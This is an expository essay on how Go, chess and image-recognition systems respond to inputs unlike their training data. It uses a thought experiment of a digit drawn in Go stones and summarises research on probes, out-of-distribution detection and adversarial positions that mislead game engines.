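# Whether AI systems can recognise patterns outside their training distribution

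## What does it mean for a pattern to lie outside what a system was trained on?

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. The strongest players today are computer programs that learned largely by playing millions of games against themselves. Suppose someone arranges the stones in the outline of a heart and gives the position to such a program. Players trying to win do not arrange stones this way, so the program has almost certainly never trained on anything similar. This case illustrates a general question in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which systems learn from examples. The question is how a system responds to an input unlike the examples it learned from.

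For the heart, that question splits into three: whether the system can report in some form that the stones make a heart, whether it can play well from the position, and whether it can notice that the position is odd, so that a user would know to trust its answers less. A good human player could probably do all three, so they are easy to confuse, but one ability can exist without the others. A child who has never heard of Go can name the heart but has no idea where to play, and a program could in principle find the best move without being able to name the heart or notice that the position is odd.

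### Distribution, shift and attack

A system's training distribution is the range of inputs that its training examples came from, along with how often each input occurs. An out-of-distribution input is one that this distribution would never or almost never produce.

The research literature mostly defines the idea for whole data sets. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, calls test data out-of-distribution when the joint distribution of inputs X and correct answers Y differs from the one in training. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer to any given input stays the same, so P(X) differs between training and test while P(Y|X) does not. Under semantic shift, the relation between inputs and answers changes as well, typically because new categories appear. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives an example of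 each. Covariate shift occurs when a recognition system is used at night and familiar categories appear in unfamiliar light, and semantic shift occurs when a system with no category for bicycles is shown a bicycle. A single Go board has no distribution of its own, so for the heart one can only ask how probable such a board was in training.

An adversarial input is one that someone chose in order to make a system fail. The standard example, which Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) recall in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, is a photograph with added static that is too faint for a person to see but ruins an image classifier's output. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) classifies adversarial examples under covariate shift, along with changes of style. This can be defended on the formal definition, but "out-of-distribution" describes how often an input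 would occur, while "adversarial" describes why somebody picked it. An input can be very strange without being adversarial, like a heart drawn for fun, or adversarial while looking ordinary, like the photograph with static. Some inputs are both strange and adversarial, such as the positions into which Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, steered a superhuman Go program using only legal moves.

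### New combinations, new styles, new tasks

"Unfamiliar" also covers several situations that call for different abilities. The heart is a new combination of familiar parts. Any short stretch of its outline is a row or bend of stones like those in ordinary games, and only the whole arrangement is new. For a system trained on photographs, a pencil drawing of a cat is a familiar object in a new style. A new task requires a kind of answer that the system was not trained to give.

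Game programs show how hard the last of these can be. DeepMind's program AlphaZero mastered Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with one learning method, but DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

The kind of novelty the heart presents depends on what the system is asked to do with it. If the system has to choose a move, the heart is a covariate shift, because the rules of Go determine which moves are good on any board and so the correct answers have not changed. Naming the shape is a new task, because a Go program cannot answer "heart". Success at one is therefore weak evidence about the other.

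### Why the boundary is a matter of degree

The simplest test of novelty, whether the system has seen exactly this input before, is too weak to be useful. The full-size Go board has about 2.08 × 10^170 legal positions (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016, *Combinatorics of Go*; figure from the Chess Programming wiki's page *John Tromp*). *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that the main run of KataGo, Wu's open-source Go program, trained on about 241 million positions from 4.2 million games. Most legal positions would never arise in sensible play, but even with only two reasonable moves at every turn, there would be about 10^30 possible lines of play after 100 moves. Almost every middle game is therefore new to KataGo, yet it plays them at a superhuman level.

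One possible test is geometric. If each input is a list of numbers, it can be treated as a point in space. The convex hull of the training set is the region made up of all weighted averages of the training points, like the space inside a rubber sheet pulled tight around them. Under this test, a system interpolates on inputs inside the hull and extrapolates on inputs outside it, where it would probably perform worse.

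Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that above roughly 100 dimensions new samples almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training examples. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point is likely to land inside the hull only once the number of examples exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d. This formula holds in the limit of large d, but applied directly to d = 100 it already gives some 10^13 examples. They found a similar effect in photographs. They took the internal representation that a standard network computes for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and kept only a few of its 512 dimensions. With ten dimensions, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images; with twenty, 26% did, and with thirty, 1%. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation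 (REx)* (2020) gives the intuition that in high dimensions nearly all the volume of a shape lies close to its boundary, so even ordinary test data require extrapolation.

AlphaZero-style Go programs encode the stones as zeros and ones, so every position is a corner of a high-dimensional cube. No corner of a cube is a weighted average of other corners, so every position that isn't in the training data lies outside its convex hull, whether or not the position contains a heart. The geometric test therefore only checks whether the exact position appeared in training, which is the test it was meant to replace.

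Inputs can also lie nearer to or farther from the training data. *Over-parameterization* (2022) likewise finds that all test images in its setting fall outside the hull, but calls the extent of the extrapolation "significant yet limited". Research on detecting unfamiliar inputs distinguishes near from far out-of-distribution data. According to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), existing detectors do well on far data, where surface and content change together, and much worse on near data. They rely so heavily on surface features that they tend to flag a familiar object in a new style as unfamiliar. Such a detector might well flag the heart, but that alone would not show that it had detected anything about the shape. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues for describing a shift instead of only reporting whether there is one, because risks and remedies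 differ even between shifts of the same type.

### The rules of Go that matter here

A stone never moves once it is on the board. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a connected group; diagonal neighbours do not count. A liberty is an empty point next to a stone or group. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures the whole group and removes it from the board, so losing a very large group means losing many stones at once.

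An eye is an empty point or small empty area that a group encloses. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe. To capture it, the opponent would have to fill both eyes, but a stone placed in either one has no liberties and captures nothing while the other eye stays open.

Territory is empty space that one colour surrounds. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the scoring most Go programs use, each player gets one point for every crossing they occupy or surround, and White gets a bonus, typically 7.5 points, for moving second. Before counting, human players agree on which stones are doomed and remove them. Programs have no way to make such an agreement, so they usually play under the Tromp–Taylor rules, which score the board automatically. Gleave and colleagues explain that under these rules an empty region counts for a colour only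 if it borders no stone of the other colour. A few stray stones that any human would consider dead can therefore stop a whole territory from counting, unless the program's version of the rules removes them as provably dead.

### How a modern Go program works

Most strong Go programs follow the design that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, set out for AlphaZero. Its core is a neural network whose input for Go is a stack of seventeen 19-by-19 grids. Sixteen of them mark the stones of each player in the current position and the seven before it, and the last gives the colour of the player to move. KataGo's input also marks stones that are short of liberties and the places of the last five moves. (A picture that someone sets up by hand has no game behind it, so it is unusual in this respect too.)

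The network has two outputs. The policy network, strictly one "head" of a shared network, assigns a probability to each of 362 moves (the 361 crossings and the pass). The value network estimates who will win. Wu describes the network as convolutional, meaning that it builds its representation of the grid from small local patches, with some added layers that pool information from the whole board. KataGo's developers announced in 2026 that its main training run would move to transformers, a design in which every part of the grid can draw directly on every other part.

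Monte Carlo tree search then checks the network's suggestions by looking ahead. It starts at the current position and walks down a tree of possible continuations, one move at a time, until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates the new position, the program adds it to the tree, and the estimate enters the running average of every move along the path. Then the next walk begins. Visits count the positions that the program examines in this way for each move it plays; AlphaZero used 800 in training. At each step of a walk KataGo follows the move c with the highest score on this formula:

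score(c) = V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + n(c))

Here V(c) is the average value found so far beneath the move, P(c) is the policy network's probability for it, n(c) is the number of earlier walks through it, and N is the total number of earlier walks through all the moves available at that point. Suppose N = 100. A move with P = 0.6, V = 0.55 and 80 earlier walks scores about 0.63. A move with P = 0.1, V = 0.50 and 3 earlier walks scores about 0.78, so the next walk goes through that one. But if the policy network gives a move a probability of one in a thousand, the second term adds at most about 0.01, and the search may never try it. The probabilities the network learned therefore largely determine which moves the search examines.

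When the program has used all its visits, it normally plays the move it visited most. Search makes it much stronger. Wang and colleagues estimated that a strong KataGo network plays at about the level of a top-100 European player without search, and well above the best humans with 4,096 visits.

Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging over a large subtree also tends to cancel out the network's errors in single positions. That holds if the network overrates some positions and underrates others. If a whole family of positions is unfamiliar and the network overrates every one of them, averaging does not remove the error.

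The network learns through self-play, in which the program plays both sides of a game. It begins with random weights and knows nothing beyond the rules. Each position in a finished game supplies two lessons: the value v should have matched the final result z, and the policy p should have matched π, the distribution of moves that the search settled on. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss

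(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²,

where the last term discourages very large weights. A better network makes the search better, and a better search gives the network better targets. AlphaZero went round this loop for 21 million games of Go in 34 hours, on thousands of specialised chips.

### Which positions self-play produces

In self-play, a program learns from games against itself rather than from a fixed collection of examples, so its training distribution changes as it improves. Games normally start from an empty board and both sides try to win, so the games come to include few positions that would arise only if a player ignored the score or failed to punish an obvious blunder.

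Wu deliberately widened this range. KataGo trains on boards from 9-by-9 to 19-by-19, and about 5% of its games give Black extra stones at the start. The policy network chooses the first moves of each game without search, about fourteen on average on a full-size board. In 2.5% of positions, the program tries an alternative move, occasionally a completely random one, and learns how to answer it. Another 5% of games branch off early into an odd opening. Wu wanted KataGo to be useful for reviewing the games of amateurs, who reach positions that two strong programs never would. All of these measures add bad or unusual moves to games that the program otherwise plays to win, so none of them produces anything close to a board where every stone is placed to form a drawing.

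Early training does not supply the missing heart shapes either. A network with random weights places stones almost anywhere, but this rarely produces a heart. KataGo also learns from a moving window of recent positions (about 22 million by the end of the main run), so the first games drop out of its training data.

Developers can also shift the distribution by hand. *Updates and a New Run*, from Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu works, describes a special run for a famous composed problem, Igo Hatsuyoron 120. About 70% of the self-play games started from positions in that problem, and the rest were ordinary games, so that KataGo would keep its general strength. Developers could do the same with hearts, but the standard procedure has no comparable source of them. Their probability is still not zero, because the policy network gives every legal move at least a small chance, and a long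 enough run of unlikely moves could produce any shape the rules allow. The definition therefore needs the words "never or almost never".

### Image classifiers and vision-language models

An image classifier goes from input to output in a single pass, without search. Its input is a grid of colour values, about 150,000 numbers per photograph in the ImageNet experiments of Balestriero and colleagues, and its output is a set of probabilities over a fixed list of labels. If "heart" is not on the list, it cannot name a heart and must divide its probabilities among the labels it has, much as a Go program must divide them among 362 moves. The classifier typically learns from photographs that people took and labelled, about a million in those experiments, so its training distribution reflects what people choose to photograph, whereas a Go program's reflects how the program itself plays. A vision-language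 model takes images and text together and answers in text, so its answers are not confined to a list. It is trained on very large collections of pictures and writing, much of it from the web. It can at least try to name the picture on the board, propose a move and say that the position looks strange, though its answers may be fluent but wrong. Outsiders usually cannot inspect its training data, so it is hard to establish that a given picture was out-of-distribution for it.

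## What could a Go program tell us about a board whose stones form a picture?

The numeral 7 makes a more exact test case than a heart, because a digit has nine rivals that a system could confuse it with. Suppose someone draws it with 17 black stones in the central nine-by-nine area and leaves the rest of the board empty:

```
● ● ● ● ● ● ● ● ●
· · · · · · · ● ·
· · · · · · ● · ·
· · · · · ● · · ·
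· · · · ● · · · ·
· · · ● · · · · ·
· · ● · · · · · ·
· ● · · · · · · ·
● · · · · · · · ·
```

Nobody seems to have published a test of a Go program on a board like this, so the example is a thought experiment. But experiments on ordinary Go positions, another board game and image classifiers show how such a test would work, and some hint at what it would find.

### A legal position with no plausible past

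To a program, a Go board is a small image. Each of its 361 points is black, white or empty, so describing the board takes at most 361 × log₂(3), or about 572 bits. This is far less than a photograph needs, but more than enough for a picture of a digit.

A position is legal if every group has at least one liberty. In the 7, the top bar and the stone just beneath it form one group of ten stones with 20 liberties. The other seven stones touch each other only diagonally, so each is its own group with four liberties. The 7 therefore consists of eight separate groups, though a person sees a single pen stroke. Solid shapes are legal too, since the stones in the middle share the liberties of the stones at the rim.

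A picture that covers every point is illegal because no group would have a liberty. A white background behind the 7 would need at least four empty points, since each of the eight black groups needs a liberty and no point touches more than two of them. By Tromp and Farnebäck's count, only about 1.2% of all the ways to make each point black, white or empty are legal, but sparse line drawings usually are.

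It is harder to explain how a game could have produced the 7. Players take turns, so 17 black stones should come with roughly as many white ones. White could have passed between black moves, 16 times in all, without ending the game, since only two passes in a row end it. Such a game would be legal but absurd. AlphaZero and KataGo both take recent moves as input, and Wu also gives KataGo a record of which moves were passes. Whoever sets up the 7 therefore has to invent a history or leave it blank, and either choice may affect the output for reasons unrelated to the picture.

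Some Go networks avoid this problem. Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, trained a network to predict the moves of expert human players and deliberately left the previous moves out of its input. They worried that the network would otherwise learn shortcuts such as playing near the last move, and would rely on the previous moves being good, which they often are not when the opponent is weak. A network like theirs would receive the 7 with no input missing, so a careful test should include one.

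### What comes out, and what is missing

Given the 7 with White to move, KataGo returns 362 move probabilities and an estimate of who will win. It also estimates the final score, with a standard deviation and a probability for each of 842 possible margins, and gives every point on the board an ownership value between −1 and 1. These outputs would presumably show Black far ahead. If both players passed immediately, Black would own all 361 points, because no empty point borders a white stone. The outputs could all be accurate, but none would identify the picture as a seven.

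Displayed in shades of grey, the ownership map might look like a 7 if the network's predictions are more confident for points with stones than for empty ones. But the person looking at the map, not the network, would be recognising the 7, as with a photocopy.

A Go program's inability to report what the stones depict does not show that it has no internal category for the picture. *The Concept of 'Cat Face'* (Taylor, 2016) says that DQN, the DeepMind program that learned to play Atari video games, processes signals that depict aliens, but that to DQN they are only an array of pixels. This is a fair description of what DQN can report. But the essay also describes a Google network that trained on unlabelled still images from ten million YouTube videos and developed something that responded to cats' faces. Internal categories can therefore form without a matching label, although digits are rarer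 on Go boards than cats are on YouTube.

The missing output is easy to add. AlphaZero's design has no output that predicts who will own a given point. Wu added one and trained it on the final boards of self-play games. In a shorter comparison run, a version without the ownership and score targets needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. A developer could similarly add ten outputs for the ten digits and train them on labelled drawings.

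Ordinary training gives a Go network no reason to learn to recognise pictures formed by the stones. KataGo's loss function penalises bad predictions of moves, winners, ownership and scores. If a 7 and a 1 call for the same moves and lead to the same result, treating them alike doesn't increase the network's loss.

A Go network almost certainly holds information about the picture in its plainest form. Clark and Storkey found that their network learned to avoid illegal moves with very close to 100% accuracy before they built in any rule against them. Most illegal moves are on points that already hold a stone, so some record of which points are full must reach the output. When the stones form a 7, that record is the silhouette of the digit.

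But a silhouette isn't a category, and Go gives a network some reason to ignore the differences that separate digits. Clark and Storkey point out that reflecting a board doesn't change the game. Reflecting it both horizontally and vertically gives a half-turn, which changes a 6 into a 9. An ideal value network would therefore give both boards the same estimate, even though reading the digits requires telling them apart.

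The network's architecture, on the other hand, does not prevent it from recognising a picture. The first layer of KataGo's convolutional network processes five-by-five patches of the board, and each standard block contains two layers that process three-by-three patches of the previous layer's output. After the first layer and one block, the activity at the centre of the board can depend on a nine-by-nine area, the size of the 7, and the largest network in Wu's paper has 20 blocks.

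### Looking inside with a linear probe

To find out what a network represents, researchers often use a linear probe. They freeze the network, run many boards through it, record the numbers that one layer produces, and train a simple classifier to predict a label from those numbers. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which applies the method to the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, gives the formula. If g is the list of numbers from the layer, the probe gives each class k the score

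l_k = w_kᵀ g,

a weighted sum with its own weights w_k, and picks the class with the highest score. The probe is kept this simple on purpose. A powerful classifier could work out the digit for itself from almost any record of the stones, and its success would reveal little about the network.

The label can be any function of the board position, even one that no Go player has a use for. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) defines a concept as any user-defined function of the network's input, such as whether the player to move has both bishops. The digit that the black stones form also fits this definition.

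A tester would draw several thousand boards, showing each digit in many places, sizes and styles, and give them all the same kind of move history. The tester would have to keep some boards out of the probe's training, because the probe could memorise a few thousand boards. A layer in Wu's largest network produces 256 numbers for each of 361 points, or 92,416 in all, so a probe for ten digits has more than 900,000 weights.

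A high score on new boards would be evidence that learning Go had made digits easier to read only if it beat the scores of two controls. The first is a probe on the raw board. The board already contains all the information about the stones, and a network's layers can only make some of it easier to read. If every 7 in the test stood in the same place, a linear classifier could find it from the stones alone. The second control is a probe on an untrained network with the same architecture. Its random weights still mix neighbouring stones into thousands of combinations, some of which will happen to separate the digits.

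Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, carried out much of this design on ordinary positions. They took 9,524 full-size games with move-by-move comments from volunteer reviewers and probed two networks, one trained to imitate human games and the other, ELF OpenGo, trained by self-play. For each position, they tried to predict which Go terms the reviewer's comment contained and which of four shapes, identified by fixed rules, were on the board. They measured success as the chance that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

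The probes averaged 0.96 on the rule-based shapes in the imitation network and 0.98 in ELF. They averaged only 0.68 and 0.70 on the terms, in large part because reviewers often don't mention what is obvious. The probes still detected the terms significantly better in the imitation network than in an untrained copy of it, so training contributed something.

One of the four shapes is a "wall", which Tomlin and colleagues define as four stones of one colour in a row. The top bar of the 7 would qualify. This is about the closest published evidence to the picture, but it isn't very close. A wall fits into a small patch, and a simple rule can find it on the raw board, which is consistent with their finding that the early layers were best for such shapes. Unlike a 7, walls also appear in game after game and affect who wins.

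Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied an AlphaZero-style program for Hex, a game in which each player tries to build a chain of pieces from one side of the board to the other. They tested it on artificial boards, which are closer to the digit case in one way. For each of nine concepts from Hex strategy, they constructed 2,500 boards. They put a small pattern of pieces somewhere on an empty board and added random enemy pieces. For the negative examples, they scattered the pieces of the pattern.

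A digit test should copy their control. They shuffled the cells of every board in the same way and trained a second set of probes on the shuffled boards. The shuffling preserves all the information but separates neighbouring cells, so patterns that mean something in Hex become noise. The probes did better on the real boards, which suggests that the network was sensitive to the patterns themselves and that the probes were not just relying on lists of occupied cells.

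A network may encode information that it never uses, so Lovering and colleagues also built positions that the program would win only if it used the concept correctly. By the end of training, it could do this for all the concepts that help a player connect. Nobody can build such a position for the 7, because recognising the digit never helps anyone win at Go. A probe might show that the information is available, but we couldn't test whether the program uses it by watching it play.

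I can't be confident of the result, but the argument so far suggests that a probe on an early or middle layer would probably identify digits better than a probe on the raw board, because these layers combine stones into lines and bends. The trained network's advantage over an untrained one could be small.

### Letting moves stand for digits

Researchers can also give a trained network a new task without changing its weights. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2018), Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein used classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs to identify handwritten digits. They placed each small digit in the middle of a larger image and assigned ten of the classifier's existing labels to the ten digits in advance, so that one kind of fish might mean 0 and another 1. Then they trained a single frame of pixels, used around every digit, until the classifier gave the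 right labels. With this frame, it identified well over 90% of new digits correctly. The method worked much less well on networks with random weights, so it seems to exploit features that the classifiers had learned from photographs.

The digit would occupy the central area of a Go board, the tester would choose the stones on the other 280 points, and ten moves along the bottom edge would stand for 0 to 9. If the network gave the eighth of these moves a higher probability than the other nine whenever the centre showed a 7, it would be identifying the digit through an output it already has.

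This would be much harder than with photographs. The frame around an ImageNet picture consists of more than 100,000 values that a computer can adjust by tiny amounts. The frame on the Go board has only 280 points, each empty, black or white, so it holds at most 280 × log₂(3), or about 444 bits, and the usual method of gradual adjustment doesn't directly apply. Every group of stones would also need a liberty. Because of these limits, failure would be only weak evidence that the network lacks the information. If the test succeeded, it would be strong evidence that the information reaches the output in usable form, though the tester would still have supplied the labelled digits and the meaning of the ten moves.

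A more conventional approach is transfer learning, in which a developer keeps most of a trained network and retrains the last part for a new task. There seems to be no published attempt to transfer a Go network to pictures. Go researchers have, however, borrowed network designs from image recognition. Clark and Storkey chose convolutional networks for Go because those networks had done so well on images.

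### Could the program notice that the board is unusual?

None of KataGo's outputs measures how familiar a position is. The standard deviation of the score comes closest, but it measures uncertainty about the final score, which can be high in an ordinary fight. The win estimate may even rise as the game gets odder, because an opponent's odd moves are usually bad. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a game in which the victim's estimated chance of winning was above 90% by move 9, although its opponent had played strangely from the start. A strong human would also have expected to win from there.

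Developers can add an external detector for unfamiliar inputs. The simplest one uses the maximum softmax probability, which is the largest probability that a classifier gives to any label, and flags an input as unfamiliar if that probability is low. This makes some sense for photographs, most of which have one right label, but many Go positions have several good moves, so the maximum can be low even when the position is familiar. The empty board, for example, has four equivalent corners, so a policy network that respects the symmetry can't give any single corner move more than 25%. The detector might well flag the empty board as unfamiliar, even though nearly every game begins with it.

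A second method measures distance in feature space. The developer runs a large sample of training positions through the network and records the activity of one layer for each. If μ is the average of these records and Σ their covariance, which describes how much the numbers vary and how far they vary together, then a new board with activity g has the squared distance

D² = (g − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (g − μ).

Dividing by the covariance in this way gives more weight to deviations in directions where training positions vary little. The developer still has to choose a threshold. One that passes 95% of ordinary positions will falsely flag about ten positions in a 200-move game.

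Whether the 7 would exceed the threshold could depend on the layer. Early layers represent the stones fairly directly, so 17 black stones and no white ones should look very strange there. A late layer may have reduced the board to something like "Black is winning everywhere", which is also true of many lopsided games.

The third method is to train a generative model, which learns to assign a likelihood to every possible input, and to flag inputs with a low one. This can fail badly, even though it seems to follow directly from the definition of an out-of-distribution input. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained several kinds of generative model on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on pictures of house numbers. The models assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers than to photographs of the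 kind they had trained on.

A toy model of Go boards shows how this can happen. Suppose it treats every point separately and makes it empty with probability 0.4, black with 0.3 and white with 0.3, as in a fairly full middle game. A typical board under this model has a probability of about 2^−567. The 7 has 344 empty points and 17 black ones, so its probability is

0.4^344 × 0.3^17 ≈ 2^−484,

which makes it about 10^25 times as probable as a typical board. The most probable board of all is the empty one. Any particular crowded board is very improbable, but there are so many of them that nearly everything the model generates is crowded. A simple input can thus get a high likelihood and still be something that the model would practically never produce.

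One remedy is to flag likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low. In the toy model, typical boards stay within a few bits of 567, so this test would flag the 7. It would also flag every normal opening, because those boards are mostly empty too. A usable detector would have to account for how far the game has gone and how stones relate to their neighbours.

If a board comes with a game record, the policy network already measures how surprising each move is, because it gives every move a probability. Taylor recounts a well-known case from the 2016 match between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's policy network put the chance that an opponent would play Lee's 78th move in the fourth game at 1 in 10,000. The move was brilliant, and AlphaGo played on as if it hadn't registered what was happening, because nothing in the program used this low probability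 as a warning. If White's 16 passes in the history of the 7 each had a similar probability, together they would be overwhelming evidence of a strange game. But they would be evidence only about the moves, so this method can't be applied to a board that someone set up without a game record.

Researchers have also tried to estimate how unreliable a network's answers are, and the Alignment Forum post *neural uncertainty estimation for alignment* lists out-of-distribution detection among the uses of such estimates. Standard tree search averages the network's evaluations without accounting for how reliable each one is. Recent work on AlphaZero uses uncertainty mainly to improve training. In 2025, *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* proposed starting extra self-play games from positions where uncertainty is high, so that the program learns more from each game. These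 positions come from self-play, though, so nothing in the method makes it particularly likely to reach a board like the 7, and it is not designed to warn a user about one.

If somebody runs the test, the most useful control will be another board with the same 17 stones scattered at random. The toy model gives the two boards exactly the same probability. A better detector might flag both because they lack white stones and a sensible history. That would be correct, since both boards are unusual, but it would not show that the detector had detected the digit. Go players produce random scatters of black stones about as rarely as they produce sevens, and only people who read digits find the seven more remarkable.

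## How well do game programs handle positions and rules they never met in training?

A board with only a 7 on it is a poor test of a program's skill, because Black wins after almost any move. A better test uses an unfamiliar position in which the choice of move decides the game and the right move is known. Finding the right move is difficult when the program plays better than anyone who could check its answers. Researchers have mostly dealt with this by composing positions whose solution is obvious to people, or by making changes that should not affect the right answer.

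### A winning rule that a beginner could follow

In an appendix to their work on adversarial policies, Wang and colleagues describe a Go position they built by hand. White has a large group on the right. Black, who moves first, has a series of columns with gaps between them. If Black joins all the columns, they close off the white group, which Black can then capture to win.

Each gap has two empty points, and a black stone on either one joins the columns. Black can therefore win by taking the other point whenever White plays in a gap, and closing any gap that is still open when White plays elsewhere. White can get both points of a gap only if Black fails to answer.

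When KataGo played a copy of itself from this position, it lost 40% of the time as Black. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo struggles because it has to follow the rule over a long sequence without a mistake. They compare this to cliff walking, a textbook exercise in which a learning program has to travel along the edge of a cliff and one wrong step ruins the attempt.

If White attacks n gaps and Black has a probability ε of failing to answer each one, Black's chance of winning is roughly (1 − ε)^n. With ten attacks, a 60% win rate corresponds to an ε of about 0.05, so KataGo could lose four games in ten even if it found the right reply 95% of the time.

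On this account, the programs fail because the task is long, and length can also cause Go programs to fail in familiar positions. In a ladder, often the first tactic beginners learn, one player keeps threatening to capture a group and the other keeps extending it, so the chase zigzags across the board until the group reaches the edge or a friendly stone. Wang and colleagues report that Go programs misjudge ladders even with thousands of search visits, because the outcome depends on stones on the far side of the board. KataGo avoids the problem only because a separate, hand-written module works out ladders and passes the result to the network.

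The 40% therefore doesn't measure the harm done by the board's strangeness alone. Testing a similar board with only one or two gaps would help separate the two causes. The figure may also understate Black's difficulties, since the same program played White on the same board, and any mistakes White made would have helped Black.

### Stones that should make no difference

Composing boards by hand is slow. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) automated the search in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* They took 99 games, some between people and some involving programs, and looked for positions where adding one or two stones would mislead a Go program without changing who was winning. They used KataGo with 800 visits to estimate the win probability, and counted a stone as meaningless if adding it changed that estimate by no more than 0.1 compared with passing. The stones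 also had to lie inside one player's territory, where a person can usually see that they have no effect.

The attack succeeded if the program played well on the original board but then, with the extra stones in place, chose a move that lowered its win probability by at least 0.5, even though the original move was still good. In one example, KataGo with 50 visits was about to kill a group of white stones. With two stones added elsewhere, it instead rescued four of its own stones, which was worth far less.

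Against KataGo's policy network without search, the attack succeeded in 70% of games with one extra stone and in 92% with up to two. One stone misled the value network in 99% of games. Lan and colleagues then tested KataGo with search on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. With 50 visits, KataGo's choice of move failed in 21% of these games after one stone and in 68% after up to two. With only ten visits, one stone was enough in 95% of the games, up from 84% without search.

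These percentages are the share of games in which the attack found at least one failure. An average game had about 600,000 possible altered positions, of which the attack on KataGo's policy network evaluated about 128,000. Most meaningless stones therefore caused no failure. Fifty visits is also far fewer than the thousands KataGo uses at its strongest.

Most of the failures were obvious to people. Three amateur players looked at 100 examples and quickly agreed that the extra stones were meaningless in 90% of them. When they also saw the move the program had originally preferred, they recognised all the errors made by the networks without search, and 70% of those made with search, as losing moves.

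Wang and colleagues object that the altered positions imply an unrealistic history of moves. The latest moves in the record that KataGo receives are the meaningless stones, or one such stone and a pass. Either way, KataGo would have wasted its own last turn, which it is unlikely to have done. Wang and colleagues add that an attacker who could dictate one of the program's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

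This is a good reason not to treat the result as a practical attack. It also raises the possibility that the history misled the network more than the unfamiliar arrangement of stones did. Lan and colleagues found some support for this. They noticed that KataGo's choice often depended too heavily on the last move, so they averaged the policy network's output over the actual move order and a reordering with a different last move. On the AlphaGo Zero games, this cut the attack's success rate from 84% to 58% with one stone and from 100% to 89% with up to two. The history clearly contributed, but the attack still worked in most games.

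### Chess positions composed to defeat engines

Chess players have long collected positions that computers handle badly. In a well-known example by the physicist Roger Penrose, Black has far more pieces, but White can hold a draw by keeping the king on light squares. Such a position is called a fortress because the stronger side cannot break in. A person can see this from the locked pawns without calculating many moves.

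*Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) tested AlphaZero on chess positions unlike those it met in training. Even with a million search visits per position, it solved only 3.64% of a set of fortresses and Penrose positions, and 11.76% of a set of puzzles that required several correct moves in a row. In the original Penrose position, which is a draw, the policy network gave the legal moves equal probability, the value network predicted a win for White, and the search predicted a loss.

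They then trained AlphaZero again, letting it start self-play games from the puzzle positions without showing it the solutions. It solved 96.23% of the Penrose set and 76.47% of the multi-move puzzles. The same design could therefore learn these positions, and had failed earlier because ordinary self-play almost never produced them.

Zahavy and colleagues also tested how far this learning spread. AlphaZero solved 88.24% of the remaining positions after training on a random part of the Penrose set, but 11.76% when trained on one Penrose position and tested on another. Training on similar positions helped a great deal, but AlphaZero didn't learn a general idea of a fortress from a single example.

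Some of the multi-move puzzles were also hard because one wrong move anywhere in the solution meant failure. Starting some games partway through the solutions and choosing moves more randomly raised the success rate to 94.11%. These figures don't estimate how well AlphaZero handles unfamiliar positions in general, because people chose the puzzles specifically to confuse engines.

As a remedy, Zahavy and colleagues trained a single network to play as a team of different players, with an extra input determining which one it plays as. Training rewards all but one of the players for putting their pieces in different places from the others. Each player searches each puzzle once, and a fixed rule picks one answer using the search statistics. On 200 puzzles known to be hard for engines, a team of this kind solved 11.06% more than its one player trained only to win. The rule often passed over a player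 that had found the solution, so the team could have done much better with perfect selection.

### Comparing an engine's answers with each other

An engine can also be tested without anyone knowing the right answer, by checking whether it evaluates equivalent positions alike. If it doesn't, at least one of its evaluations is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, in this way. They gave it 400 visits per position, enough for superhuman play. It scored positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

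One check used 400,000 positions from a database of games, swapping the two colours and turning the board round to produce equivalent positions. The evaluation moved by more than 0.05 in 0.4% of cases, and by more than 0.25 in 0.01%. A second check used 200,000 random positions without pawns. Pawns move in only one direction and castling depends on where the king and rook start, so a chess position without pawns or castling can be rotated or reflected freely. These changes moved the evaluation by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases, by more than 0.25 in 0.6%, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%.

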